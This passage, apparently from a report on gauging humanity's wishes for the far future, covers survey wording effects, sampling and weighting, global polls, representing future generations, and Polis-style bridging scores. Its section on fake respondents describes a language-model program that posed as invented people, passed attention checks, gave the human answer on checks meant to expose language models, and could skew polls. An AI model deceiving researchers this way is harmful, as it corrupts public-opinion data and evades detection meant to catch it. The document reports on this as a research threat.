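People can want something for themselves without thinking the world would be better if everyone had it. Someone may want to stay young, for example, but fear a world in which no ruler ever dies of old age. In the privately commissioned polls, 66% would have chosen endless youth for themselves, but only 35% thought that the technology to extend healthy, youthful life should be a top priority for humanity, and another 35% thought it should not. Other proposals for society as a whole also had less support than endless youth for oneself. Cognitive enhancement for everyone was favoured by 42% and opposed by 19%. Only 23% favoured a cheap, safe and painless way for people to change their appearance at will, and 37% opposed it.

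Personal questions do not always get more support than general ones, though. Only 27% of respondents wanted to have their own bodies preserved after death and revived decades later, and 46% did not. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, which Donner and colleagues discuss, 38% said they would want medical treatments that slow ageing, and 41% said such treatments would be good for society. Yet 68% thought that most other people would want them. To measure the effect properly, a researcher would have to ask a random half of the sample the personal form of a question and the other half the general form.

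People also fill in details that the question leaves out. The private pollster expected over 80% to welcome a world in which everyone could work on whatever they liked, as much as they liked, and still live well, while robots did the rest. Only 51% did, and 25% opposed it. Thinking that the robots had put people off, the pollster tried a version in which goods appeared by magic, at nobody's expense. Support fell to 38% and opposition rose to 34%. A third version gave everyone ten times their present income, and 39% supported it. Respondents may have doubted that such an offer could be honest, or expected idleness or inflation, but their yes-or-no answers don't show which.

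A sponsor with a cause can give respondents details that favour it. A4LI (2025), a group that campaigns for longevity research, polled 755 registered American voters. At the start of its question, it told them that leading scientists had identified cellular ageing as the root cause of nine of the ten leading causes of death, including heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's. It then asked about research to treat ageing as a way to prevent, delay or reverse all these diseases, and 80% were in favour. The figure may well be accurate for that question, but it is a better measure of support for curing diseases such as cancer than of support for ending ageing.

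Mentioning costs can lower support for space programmes. In a 2003 survey by CNN, USA Today and Gallup, cited by the television station KTVZ, support for a new programme to send astronauts to the Moon was 22 percentage points lower when the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars". Questions that don't mention a price therefore probably overstate support for settling space. Ipsos' *Americans express pride in U.S. space program* reports that 59% of 1,021 US adults in April 2026 thought it important for NASA to land astronauts on Mars, while 90% thought it important to monitor the Earth's climate, weather and natural disasters. The Mars question was about a landing, so it is weak evidence of support for a settlement.

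### How bad human extinction would be

The best controlled evidence on wording concerns extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most put them in that order. They then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and everyone dead.

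If only the deaths matter, the difference between nobody dying and 80% of people dying is four times as large as the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. If the lost future matters more, the second difference is larger, because the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 80% could rebuild civilisation. Schubert and colleagues say that people who judge the second difference to be larger find extinction "uniquely bad".

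They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only participants who had ranked "no catastrophe" as the best outcome and extinction as the worst.

| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die (no further text) | 23% | 19% |
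| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to draw attention away from the victims, and in Britain each roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States, the effect of the sterilisation version was too small to rule out chance. Among 71 people who considered reducing extinction risk the most important cause, about 86% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

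The utopia version describes a different future, so people can answer it differently without being inconsistent. The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret, because the share doubled even though the three outcomes stayed the same. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people who answer without the reminder often fail to think about the long term. In support, they found that participants who did better on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder also included the main argument for one side, that humanity could have a long future if some people survived and none if everybody died. A reminder to think of the victims might have pushed the answers the other way, and an even-handed version would have included both.

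Earlier questions can also change later answers. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about a risk to one city of a million people. Yet the two groups gave extinction similar priority when they then weighed it against healthcare, education and other current issues. People seem to have made up the threshold when asked, with little connection to what they wanted society to do.

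The measure of priority was not stable either. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risk), the control group averaged +0.54 in that experiment, from January 2023, and −0.68 in another experiment two months later. The January participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have raised their answers. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so the samples may also have differed.

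### Answers from people with no opinion

Many people have never thought about the questions in these surveys. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 2,012 American adults about longer lives, 54% had heard nothing about medical treatments that might extend life by decades, and only 7% had heard a lot. Yet 94% gave an answer when asked whether they would want treatments to slow ageing. Some of them must have formed their view on the spot. Others may have had no view and picked an answer because the interviewer expected one.

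Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, an idea from Philip Converse's 1964 work on American voters. A single survey cannot identify them, because a random "yes" looks like any other, but researchers can ask the same people again some months later. People who choose at random between yes and no will change their answer about half the time, while people with a settled view will mostly repeat it.

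Random answers also pull the result towards an even split. Suppose that 40% of a sample have a view on ending ageing, with three quarters of them in favour, and the other 60% choose at random. The poll will show 60% in favour (30% who mean it and 30% who picked it by chance), although support among people with a view is 75%.

Offering a "don't know" option means that people without a view don't have to be counted for or against. In the privately commissioned polls, which offered "not sure", 37% favoured settling space and 16% opposed it, so nearly half took neither side. But people also choose "don't know" when they are torn, find the question unclear or want to finish quickly. In the will matrix, people who are torn, people who are indifferent and people who have never considered the item need different entries, but a single "don't know" option groups them together.

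Other respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a tendency researchers call acquiescence. If 20% of a sample agree with everything and the rest divide evenly, 60% will agree that humans should settle other planets, and 60% will agree that they should stay on Earth. Pollsters can detect this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, or avoid it by asking people to choose between two positions.

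In a US sample of 185 people surveyed by Coleman and colleagues, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Acquiescence may have contributed to this difference. People can also agree with a statement without giving anything up, whereas moving one issue up a ranking pushes another down.

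### Ratings, rankings, pairs and budgets

Questionnaires collect answers in four main formats, and each puts something different in the cell.

| Format | What goes in the cell | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on a scale | A number for each item separately | Trade-offs, and whether two people use the scale alike |
| Ranking | The item's place in an order | The distance between places, and whether the person wants the item at all |
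| Choice between pairs | Which of two items the person prefers | How strong the preference is |
| Budget of votes | The item's share of a fixed total | How much the person cares about the whole list |

Ratings fit the will matrix most directly, because the formula for scoring a future adds them up, but people can rate everything as important. In an early study by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans rated work against extinction as more important to fund than other areas of government such as education and health care, with an average of 5.43 on a seven-point scale. That is hard to reconcile with sixth place in a ranking. Adding the ratings also assumes that Amina's 5 means as much as Bo's 5, though one of them may reserve the top of the scale for matters of life and death.

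Rankings make people choose between outcomes, but they don't show how strongly people prefer one to another. In the experiment on extinction, large majorities ranked the three outcomes in the same order, so a table of ranks would show almost complete agreement. Schubert and colleagues found the disagreement only by asking people to compare the distances between the outcomes. An average rank can also mislead. In Coleman and colleagues' study, the ranks for extinction had a standard deviation of 2.73, more than the 2.29 expected if people had ranked it at random. Many participants must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom, so sixth place reflects the view of rather few.

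People find options easiest to judge in pairs, so paired comparisons suit questions about whole futures. They can also reveal a trade-off between the number and length of lives, which a rating of "people live to 150" could not. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey in which 198 Britons chose between worlds with fewer, longer lives and worlds with more, shorter ones. A world of 2 million people who live for 100 years won 69% of the votes against a world of 64 million who live for 75, although the larger world contains 24 times as many years of life. Once lives reached about 150 years, people began to favour more lives over still longer ones.

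Comparing every pair of items is impractical for long lists. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 66 for Tegmark's twelve scenarios and 19,900 for a list of 200 items. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need 55 hours to compare every pair on the longer list, but about half an hour to rate every item. Researchers therefore show each person a few pairs and estimate the rest.

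With a budget, people divide a fixed number of votes among the items, which shows both how they rank the items and how strongly they prefer one to another. In a variant called quadratic voting, casting n votes on one item takes n² credits. A hundred credits are enough for ten votes on a single item or five votes on each of four, which discourages people from putting all their credits on one item. But since everyone gets the same budget, the results can't distinguish a person who cares deeply about the year 2200 from one who hardly cares if both divide their votes in the same proportions. A budget also needs a complete list of items. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what share of global income the world should spend on reducing the risk of extinction. The median answer was 11%, compared with an estimated 2% at present, but respondents didn't have to say where the extra money would come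 from.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Questionnaires of any format are most useful for comparing groups or dates, because everyone answers the same item. Coleman and colleagues found that 69% of their American sample and 70% of their Chinese sample thought it would be bad if humans went extinct within the next 100 years. In the privately commissioned polls, the share of Americans who thought superhuman AI would ever be possible rose from 25% in mid-2025 to 35% about half a year later. Such comparisons remain valid even if the wording raises everyone's answers by the same amount, provided that any translation keeps the meaning.

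The 66% who would live forever and the 33% who would take the pill were responding to particular offers, so neither figure measures the share of Americans who want ageing to end. Questionnaires also rarely record people's reasons, and they cannot record a wish that the researchers left off the list. When Hatfield and Trueblood discussed the message from aliens with people in person, most people tried to combine several of the four options. Some suggested that Sir David Attenborough or the Queen should decide, and others proposed psychologists, children or the toss of a coin.

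## Whose answers are in the sample

Most of the surveys in the previous section questioned between a few hundred and a few thousand people in one country. The full will matrix has about 8 billion rows, so anyone describing humanity has to use a few thousand people to represent the rest.

This can work if chance decides who takes part. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well. If everyone on Earth had the same chance of selection, and everyone selected answered, a sample of 1,000 would usually give the share of people who want to end ageing to within about 3 percentage points.

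Nobody has a list of all living people, so pollsters draw a separate sample in each country. The Gallup World Poll does this on the largest scale. According to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook*, it typically questions 1,000 people in each of more than 150 countries and areas, using the major languages of each. Gallup telephones people where phone coverage is at least 80% or phone surveys are customary. In much of the rest of the world, it sends interviewers to randomly selected households, so people there can take part even if they cannot read or lack internet access.

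Other organisations can add their own questions. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, does so every two years, and its *About the Poll* reports 143,459 interviews in 140 countries for the 2026 edition. In most years, Gallup's samples represent over 98% of the world's population aged 15 and older, according to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). A sponsor with enough money could presumably ask about life in 2200 in the same way, but most global surveys use cheaper methods.

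### Three surveys of the world

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) commissioned a survey about AI that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) describes it as covering 21 countries and 36 languages and "representing 63% of the world's population". The 63% is the combined population of the 21 countries. The roughly 3 billion people in other countries, including Mexico, Ethiopia, Iran and Vietnam, could not take part.

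Interviewers telephoned people in 19 of the countries, while respondents in Germany and the United States answered online. Phone interviews can include people who cannot read, but they miss people without a phone and people who speak none of the 36 languages. UNDP aimed for about 1,000 respondents per country, so Comoros, with fewer than a million inhabitants, supplied 1,002 and China 1,008. Similar sample sizes make sense for comparing countries, but in a simple average of all the answers, each inhabitant of Comoros would count more than 1,500 times as much as each inhabitant of China.

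For its 75th anniversary in 2020, the United Nations opened a one-minute survey called UN75 to everyone. One question asked people to picture the world in 25 years and choose, from a list of eleven, up to three things they would most want to see, such as less conflict or better access to healthcare. *Shaping Our Future Together* (United Nations, 2021) analyses 1,220,848 responses in 64 languages and reports that "more environmental protection" came first.

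Respondents volunteered, or answered because a school, charity or UN office had told them about the survey. The survey received 78,375 answers from Chad and 30,115 from China, so a person in Chad was more than 200 times as likely to take part as a person in China. Respondents also stated their own country, and 16 chose Bouvet Island, which has no inhabitants, while 674 chose North Korea, where hardly anyone can use the internet. The organisers collected some answers by text message and through an app that worked offline, but people without a phone could take part only if someone came to ask them.

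The overall results depend on this mix of respondents. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 73% of respondents named climate change and the environment among the main threats to the future, compared with 37% in sub-Saharan Africa. That region supplied a third of all answers, more than double its share of the world's population. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. "More employment opportunities" rose from tenth place in April 2020 to sixth in December. The United Nations suggests that people were reacting to job losses in the pandemic, but a change in who was answering could also have caused the rise.

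As a check, Pew Research Center and the polling firm Edelman Intelligence questioned about 50,000 people in 50 countries, using samples meant to be representative. In 12 of Edelman's 36 countries, including Nigeria and Pakistan, the sample represented only people with internet access. The discussions that accompanied the survey drew an even narrower group. The Global Observatory's *UN75 Observance* (2020) notes that over 100 of the first 387 discussions took place in North America.

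The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs the third survey, Global Dialogues. In each round, about 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries answer questions online about AI and rate one another's statements. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls the participants "a representative sample of the globe". Prolific, the company that recruits them, allots places to each region in proportion to its population. But where participants are hard to find, places go to anyone in the region on a first-come, first-served basis, so people from one country can take places that would otherwise go to its neighbours. The survey misses everyone who is offline, cannot read or has never signed up to answer questions for money.

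Closed states are a problem for all these methods. Even when pollsters can work in such a country, respondents may fear that officials are listening, and they are unlikely to say frankly who they think should govern in 2100.

### Correcting the balance with weights

If researchers know how a sample differs from the population, they can correct for it by giving some answers more weight than others. Suppose the world has two regions. Region X has 60% of the population but only 200 of the 1,000 respondents, and 70% of them say yes to ending ageing. Region Y has 40% of the population and 800 respondents, and 40% of them say yes. Without weighting, 46% of respondents say yes. Weighting each region by its share of the population raises the figure to 58%.

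Each region's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which gives 3 for X (0.6 / 0.2) and 0.5 for Y (0.4 / 0.8). The weighted result is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, so weighting turns a majority against into a majority in favour.

The correction makes the result less precise, because 200 people now supply 60% of it. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision:

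effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 200 × 3 + 800 × 0.5 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 200 × 9 + 800 × 0.25 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, and the margin of error grows from about 3 points to over 4.

UNDP's survey had 21,214 respondents. Weighting each country by its population would reduce the effective sample size to about 5,700, because China and India have more than half of the people in the 21 countries but supplied less than a tenth of the answers.

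Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, apply similar calculations to Global Dialogues. Their index is the share of a sample that is already in the right place. In the example, 400 of the 1,000 respondents would have to move from Y to X to match the population, so the index is 0.6. In general, if p is a group's share of the sample and q its share of the population:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of |p − q| over all groups)

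Averaged over seven rounds, Global Dialogues scores 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continents, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. Even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 could score no higher than 0.79 on these combinations, because there are 2,699 of them. Weighting would reduce the average round of 1,075 people to an effective size of 189. That figure also includes a deduction for respondents who could not be matched to a group in the population figures. For combinations of country and urban or rural residence, the effective size falls to about 96, because so few rural people answer online.

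A sample can have a large effective size and still score badly on the index. The World Values Survey, which has asked people about their values since the 1980s, interviews about 57,600 people per round and has an effective size of 5,695. But it scores only 0.20 on the index, because it covers about 40 countries. Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend publishing both numbers. Weighting cannot make up for a country with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight.

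Weighting also assumes that the people who answered resemble the rest of their group. Suppose the 200 respondents in region X are all online, but half of the region's inhabitants are offline, and only 30% of those would say yes. Then the true figure is 50% for X and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46% for the world. The raw figure was right by accident and the weighted result of 58% is 12 points too high, but no one could tell this from the data.

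### Why a huge sample can be worth little

It is tempting to make up for a poor sample with a very large one. Meng shows why this usually fails, with an equation that holds for any sample, however the researchers obtained it:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered, and σ is the spread of opinion, which is 0.5 when people split evenly between yes and no. The important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between taking part and saying yes. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero because chance decides who takes part. When people choose whether to take part, ρ can be larger, and even tiny values matter.

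From this Meng derives a second kind of effective size, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. Unlike Kish's, it takes bias into account:

effective size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Meng used a survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate the correlation between whether people reported their vote and whether they supported Donald Trump. It was about −0.005. At that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

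Suppose 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people answer a question about ending ageing. This is roughly the number of Claude users in Anthropic's interview study. The fraction f is 0.00001. We don't know ρ, so we assume it is 0.0005. The effective sample size is then 0.00001 / 0.0005², or 40 people. If ρ is 0.001, it is 10. Meng's 0.005 is impossible here, because on an evenly split question the correlation in such a small fraction of the population cannot exceed about 0.003, even if only supporters answer.

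Even a correlation of 0.0005 means that supporters are about 1.4 times as likely to take part as opponents. If the world is evenly split, the survey will show 58% in favour, with a conventional margin of error of a third of a percentage point. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would shrink the margin but leave the result at 58%. Landemore's proposed consultation through chatbots would face the same problem. If a billion people answered and supporters were 1.3 times as likely to do so as opponents, the correlation would be about 0.05, and the billion answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 57 people.

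In 2021, the US government's count of adults vaccinated against COVID-19 gave researchers a way to check surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. In April, a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been as accurate, and by May the survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 respondents per round was 14 points too high. The smallest, an online panel by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 respondents, was about 4 points off, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

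Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree and did not correct for this. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau weighted its answers by both education and race, and its estimate was still far too high. Small surveys are not always reliable either. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at also missed the official figure.

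In their reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), the Facebook survey's designers agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but argued that no single number can measure a survey's value for every purpose. For deciding which areas needed resources, they estimated its effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The will matrix could also be useful for comparing places even if its totals were wrong, but only if its bias stayed roughly constant. Bradley and colleagues found that the two big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

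The effect was even larger in India. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a version of the Facebook survey there, with a typical weekly sample of 25,000, was only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. A smaller, more carefully designed survey was only as accurate as a random sample of 9.

All these calculations needed an official count, and there is no official count of how many people want humans to live off Earth. Meng points out that a sample contains no direct information about its own ρ. Researchers who ask volunteers about the far future can therefore only guess how large a random sample would be equally accurate.

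### Whether the question means the same everywhere

Even a perfect sample gives misleading comparisons if people in different countries understand the same question differently. Before adding questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, Gallup tested them in 48 interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and that an abstract definition confused them. Gallup's final version names common uses of AI and gives country-specific examples of AI tools.

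The interviewers also asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, but many would not choose. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and others distinguished AI's effects on themselves from its effects on other people. Gallup replaced the choice with a yes-or-no question about each feeling. Lau and Nugroho still do not know whether the definition will produce comparable answers in over 140 countries. Items such as "humans keep the final say over machines" would need at least as much testing, since "final say" could mean a legal right, a technical control or a custom.

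Cultures also differ in whether people tend to choose the ends of an answer scale or the middle, and in how readily people agree with a statement whatever it says. If people in two countries want an item equally strongly, but those in one usually enter 3 and those in the other 1, the first country has three times the influence on the total. An analyst could rescale each person's ratings to have the same average and spread, but this would also erase real differences between people who want a great deal changed and people who are mostly content.

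Another method is to have everyone rate the same imaginary cases as well as their own situation. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans. But when respondents also rated short descriptions of other people's situations, many in China placed themselves below a character with no say at all, and the corrected comparison put Mexico ahead. Researchers could try this with the far future by describing a few societies for everyone to rate, though people in different countries would have to understand the descriptions the same way.

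### Fake respondents

Online panels pay people to answer, which attracts fraud. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by a researcher named Litman, who found social networks where people exchange advice on getting into surveys. Many respondents who looked like bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

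In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood describes building a program that answers surveys by itself. It used OpenAI's o4-mini, which far stronger models have since replaced. In each trial it answered as an invented person, with an age, income, education and home state, and kept its answers consistent with those details. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. When a question asked humans to type one thing and language models another, it gave the human answer every time. It could also follow instructions to push a poll's result in a chosen direction.

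Researchers disagree about whether such programs are already common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that filling in a survey from a link is much easier than joining a panel, building a believable history and passing repeated checks of identity and device. They say that nobody has shown a program doing all this unnoticed, and that Westwood has not released the code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their distinction between filling in a survey and getting through a panel's checks is sound.

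Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a newer study that found no such infiltration so far. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, though an outside expert on survey fraud called the analysis rigorous. Real people who use AI to help them answer are a more immediate problem. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions, so a chatbot may have helped write some of the wishes for the future that surveys collect.

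Weighting makes fraud more effective. In the two-region example, a fake respondent who claims to live in X counts for six times as much as one who claims to live in Y. Someone trying to shift a global result would do best to pose as a member of a group that rarely answers, because the organisers also have the fewest genuine answers from that group for comparison. Interviewing people in randomly selected homes largely prevents this but costs much more.

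### Children and future people

Gallup's samples begin at age 15, which leaves out about a quarter of humanity. A child who is five today may well be alive in 2100, unlike almost anyone who answers these surveys. The United Nations tried to reach young people through youth surveys and online games, but about 70% of the 123,862 answers to the youth surveys came from Mozambique and Côte d'Ivoire.

Parents could answer for their children, much as the demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents vote on their children's behalf. In the will matrix, this would mean copying the parent's ratings into the child's row. It would give parents more influence but add no evidence of what the child wants.

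People who do not exist yet cannot answer, although they could easily outnumber us. If 130 million babies continue to be born each year, about 23 billion people will be born by 2200, nearly three times the present population.

In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues developed "future design", in which some participants speak as members of a future generation. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea in a laboratory game. Small groups chose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable one that left more money for later groups. When one member was assigned to speak for the later groups, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% otherwise.

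The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried this with residents in 2015, to plan for 2060. Some groups discussed the town's future as themselves, and others as people living there in 2060. The present-day groups tended to start from current problems, while the 2060 groups were readier to propose ambitious changes and to accept sacrifices now. The two kinds of group then negotiated a joint list of measures.

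These results show that taking on the role changes what people choose, but not that people in 2060 would agree with the choices. In the game, everyone knew that later groups wanted more money. But nobody knows whether the people of 2200 will want ageing to end, and participants who speak for them may repeat their own opinions or say what the organisers seem to expect. An imagined answer is therefore better evidence of what living people think they owe to their descendants than of what the descendants will want.

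Some governments have appointed officials to represent future people. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies and review their work but cannot overrule them. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office four years later. Future people could not object to this change, and they cannot dismiss a representative who misjudges their interests.

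No choice of representative removes the difficulty that our decisions affect who will exist, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If most people live off Earth in 2200, they will be different individuals from those who would have lived here, and they may be glad that their ancestors left. If everyone stays, the people alive then may be just as glad of that. Each population might then approve of the future it lives in, so even with a perfect forecast of their ratings, we would not know which future to choose.

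## Statements that participants write and rate

Questionnaires limit people to the wishes that researchers thought of. In a collective response system, participants both write and rate the statements. Each new statement adds a column to the will matrix, and each rating fills a cell.

### How Polis groups people

Polis, an open-source program from 2012, is the best documented of these systems. The organiser posts an open question, such as "What should life be like in 2200?", and usually adds a few starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements, of up to 140 characters. Participants cannot reply to statements, so someone who objects to one can only vote against it or write another.

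According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the software records votes in a table of participants and statements, with agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells stay blank because few people see every statement. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with a median of 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes. At those sizes, votes fill about a quarter of the table. Polis provisionally fills each blank with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out people who have voted fewer than seven times.

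Polis then reduces the columns to two dimensions by principal component analysis, the method that semiometry uses for words. If people who want to end ageing usually also want to settle other planets, and people who oppose one usually oppose the other, a single position on a line can represent both answers. Polis finds the two lines along which participants differ most and places everyone on the resulting map. Someone who has voted on few statements would appear near the centre, because most of their row consists of averages. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C / Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number the person has voted on. For someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

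Polis then groups people who are close together on the map. It tries two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that makes members of each group most similar to one another and most different from people in other groups.

These groups are less definite than they look on screen. Polis always forms at least two, even if opinion is spread evenly across the map. It also starts each calculation from the previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the outcome. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, though neither version is necessarily the right one. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also doubts that this standard clustering method is suited to making sense of a public debate.

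### Scores for common ground

Polis estimates the share of a group g that agrees with a statement c as follows:

P(g, c) = (1 + number in g who agree) / (2 + number in g who voted)

The extra 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing extreme results. With no votes the estimate is ½, and a single vote in favour raises it to ⅔ instead of 100%. With 90 votes in favour out of 100, it is 91/102, or 89%. (A footnote in Revel and Pénigaud swaps the 1 and the 2, which can give rates above 100%.)

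To find the statements that set a group apart, Polis divides the group's rate of agreement by the rate among everyone else. If 80% of a group and 20% of the others agree, the ratio is 4. Polis also considers how likely such a difference is to arise by chance. To find common ground, it multiplies all the groups' rates of agreement together. The product is high only if every group tends to agree.

On Remesh, which the United Nations has used in more than 60 consultations, a moderator takes participants through about ten questions in 15 to 60 minutes, often live. Participants answer in their own words, vote on some of each other's answers and choose between pairs of them. The choices between pairs show which of two popular answers people prefer, whereas Polis records only whether they agree with each. A statistical model predicts the votes that people did not cast. The organisers define groups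 in advance, for example by nationality or age, and can rank answers by the agreement rate in whichever group agrees least with each one.

Ranking statements by support from groups that otherwise disagree is called bridging. The choice of score matters. In this example, the larger group has 80% of the participants:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Product | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
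| Statement A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 | 40% |
| Statement B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 60% |

A simple count of votes puts A first. The product gives a tie, and the lowest rate puts B first.

### Two unusual people who agree

Revel and Pénigaud object that bridging can present an unusual agreement as common ground. They imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, with each party united on its own views, except that one Republican and one Democrat agree with each other on a couple of issues. They say bridging would treat the views those two share as representative of everyone.

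Suppose all 200 people vote. A statement that only the two unusual members support has an agreement rate of 1% in each party. A statement that all the Republicans and none of the Democrats support has rates of 100% and 0%. If we rank statements by their lowest rate, the first ranks higher, with 1% against 0%, so the objection is correct. Polis's product gives the opposite ranking, because the first statement scores (2/102)², or about 0.0004, and the second scores (101/102) × (1/102), or about 0.0097.

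Anyone who saw the 1% figure would know that the statement isn't common ground, and a minimum level of support would exclude it. The statement is more likely to be mistaken for common ground when few people have voted. Suppose only two people from each party have voted on each statement, and the voters on the first one happen to include both unusual members. Polis then estimates its support at ½ in each party, for a product of 0.25. The Republican statement gets ¾ × ¼, or 0.19, and ranks lower. A minimum level of support no longer helps because 50% looks like reasonable support, so only more votes would reveal the mistake.

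Another of their examples doesn't depend on unusual people. If 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, and 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another, both scores rank the second higher, even though most members of each party don't support it. A bridging score can therefore pick out the least one-sided statement in a set even when none of the statements is common ground. Anyone using it to interpret a will matrix also needs the approval rates.

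### Taxi drivers and peacebuilders

The best-known Polis consultation, held in Taiwan in 2015, was about how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Small and colleagues analysed votes on the 98 statements that the moderators kept, using only the 1,238 people who had voted at least seven times. The participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers.

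Wording made a large difference. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A fixed questionnaire might have included only the first version and recorded a deeper division than existed. The developers of Polis say that such consultations have directly affected legislation in Taiwan. The Uber consultation was about current transport rules, so it provides little evidence about whether the method works for questions about distant centuries, which people have not experienced.

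For *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues tested Remesh under harder conditions, during the war in Gaza. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. About 120 people from all three groups then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

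The organisers selected statements whose lowest predicted agreement rate was above a threshold. They added some that scored well on the algorithm behind Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X. This algorithm estimates a statement's support after allowing for which side each voter is on. A language model merged statements that expressed the same idea, and Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked its wording. Participants then voted on every merged statement, so the result did not depend on predicted votes.

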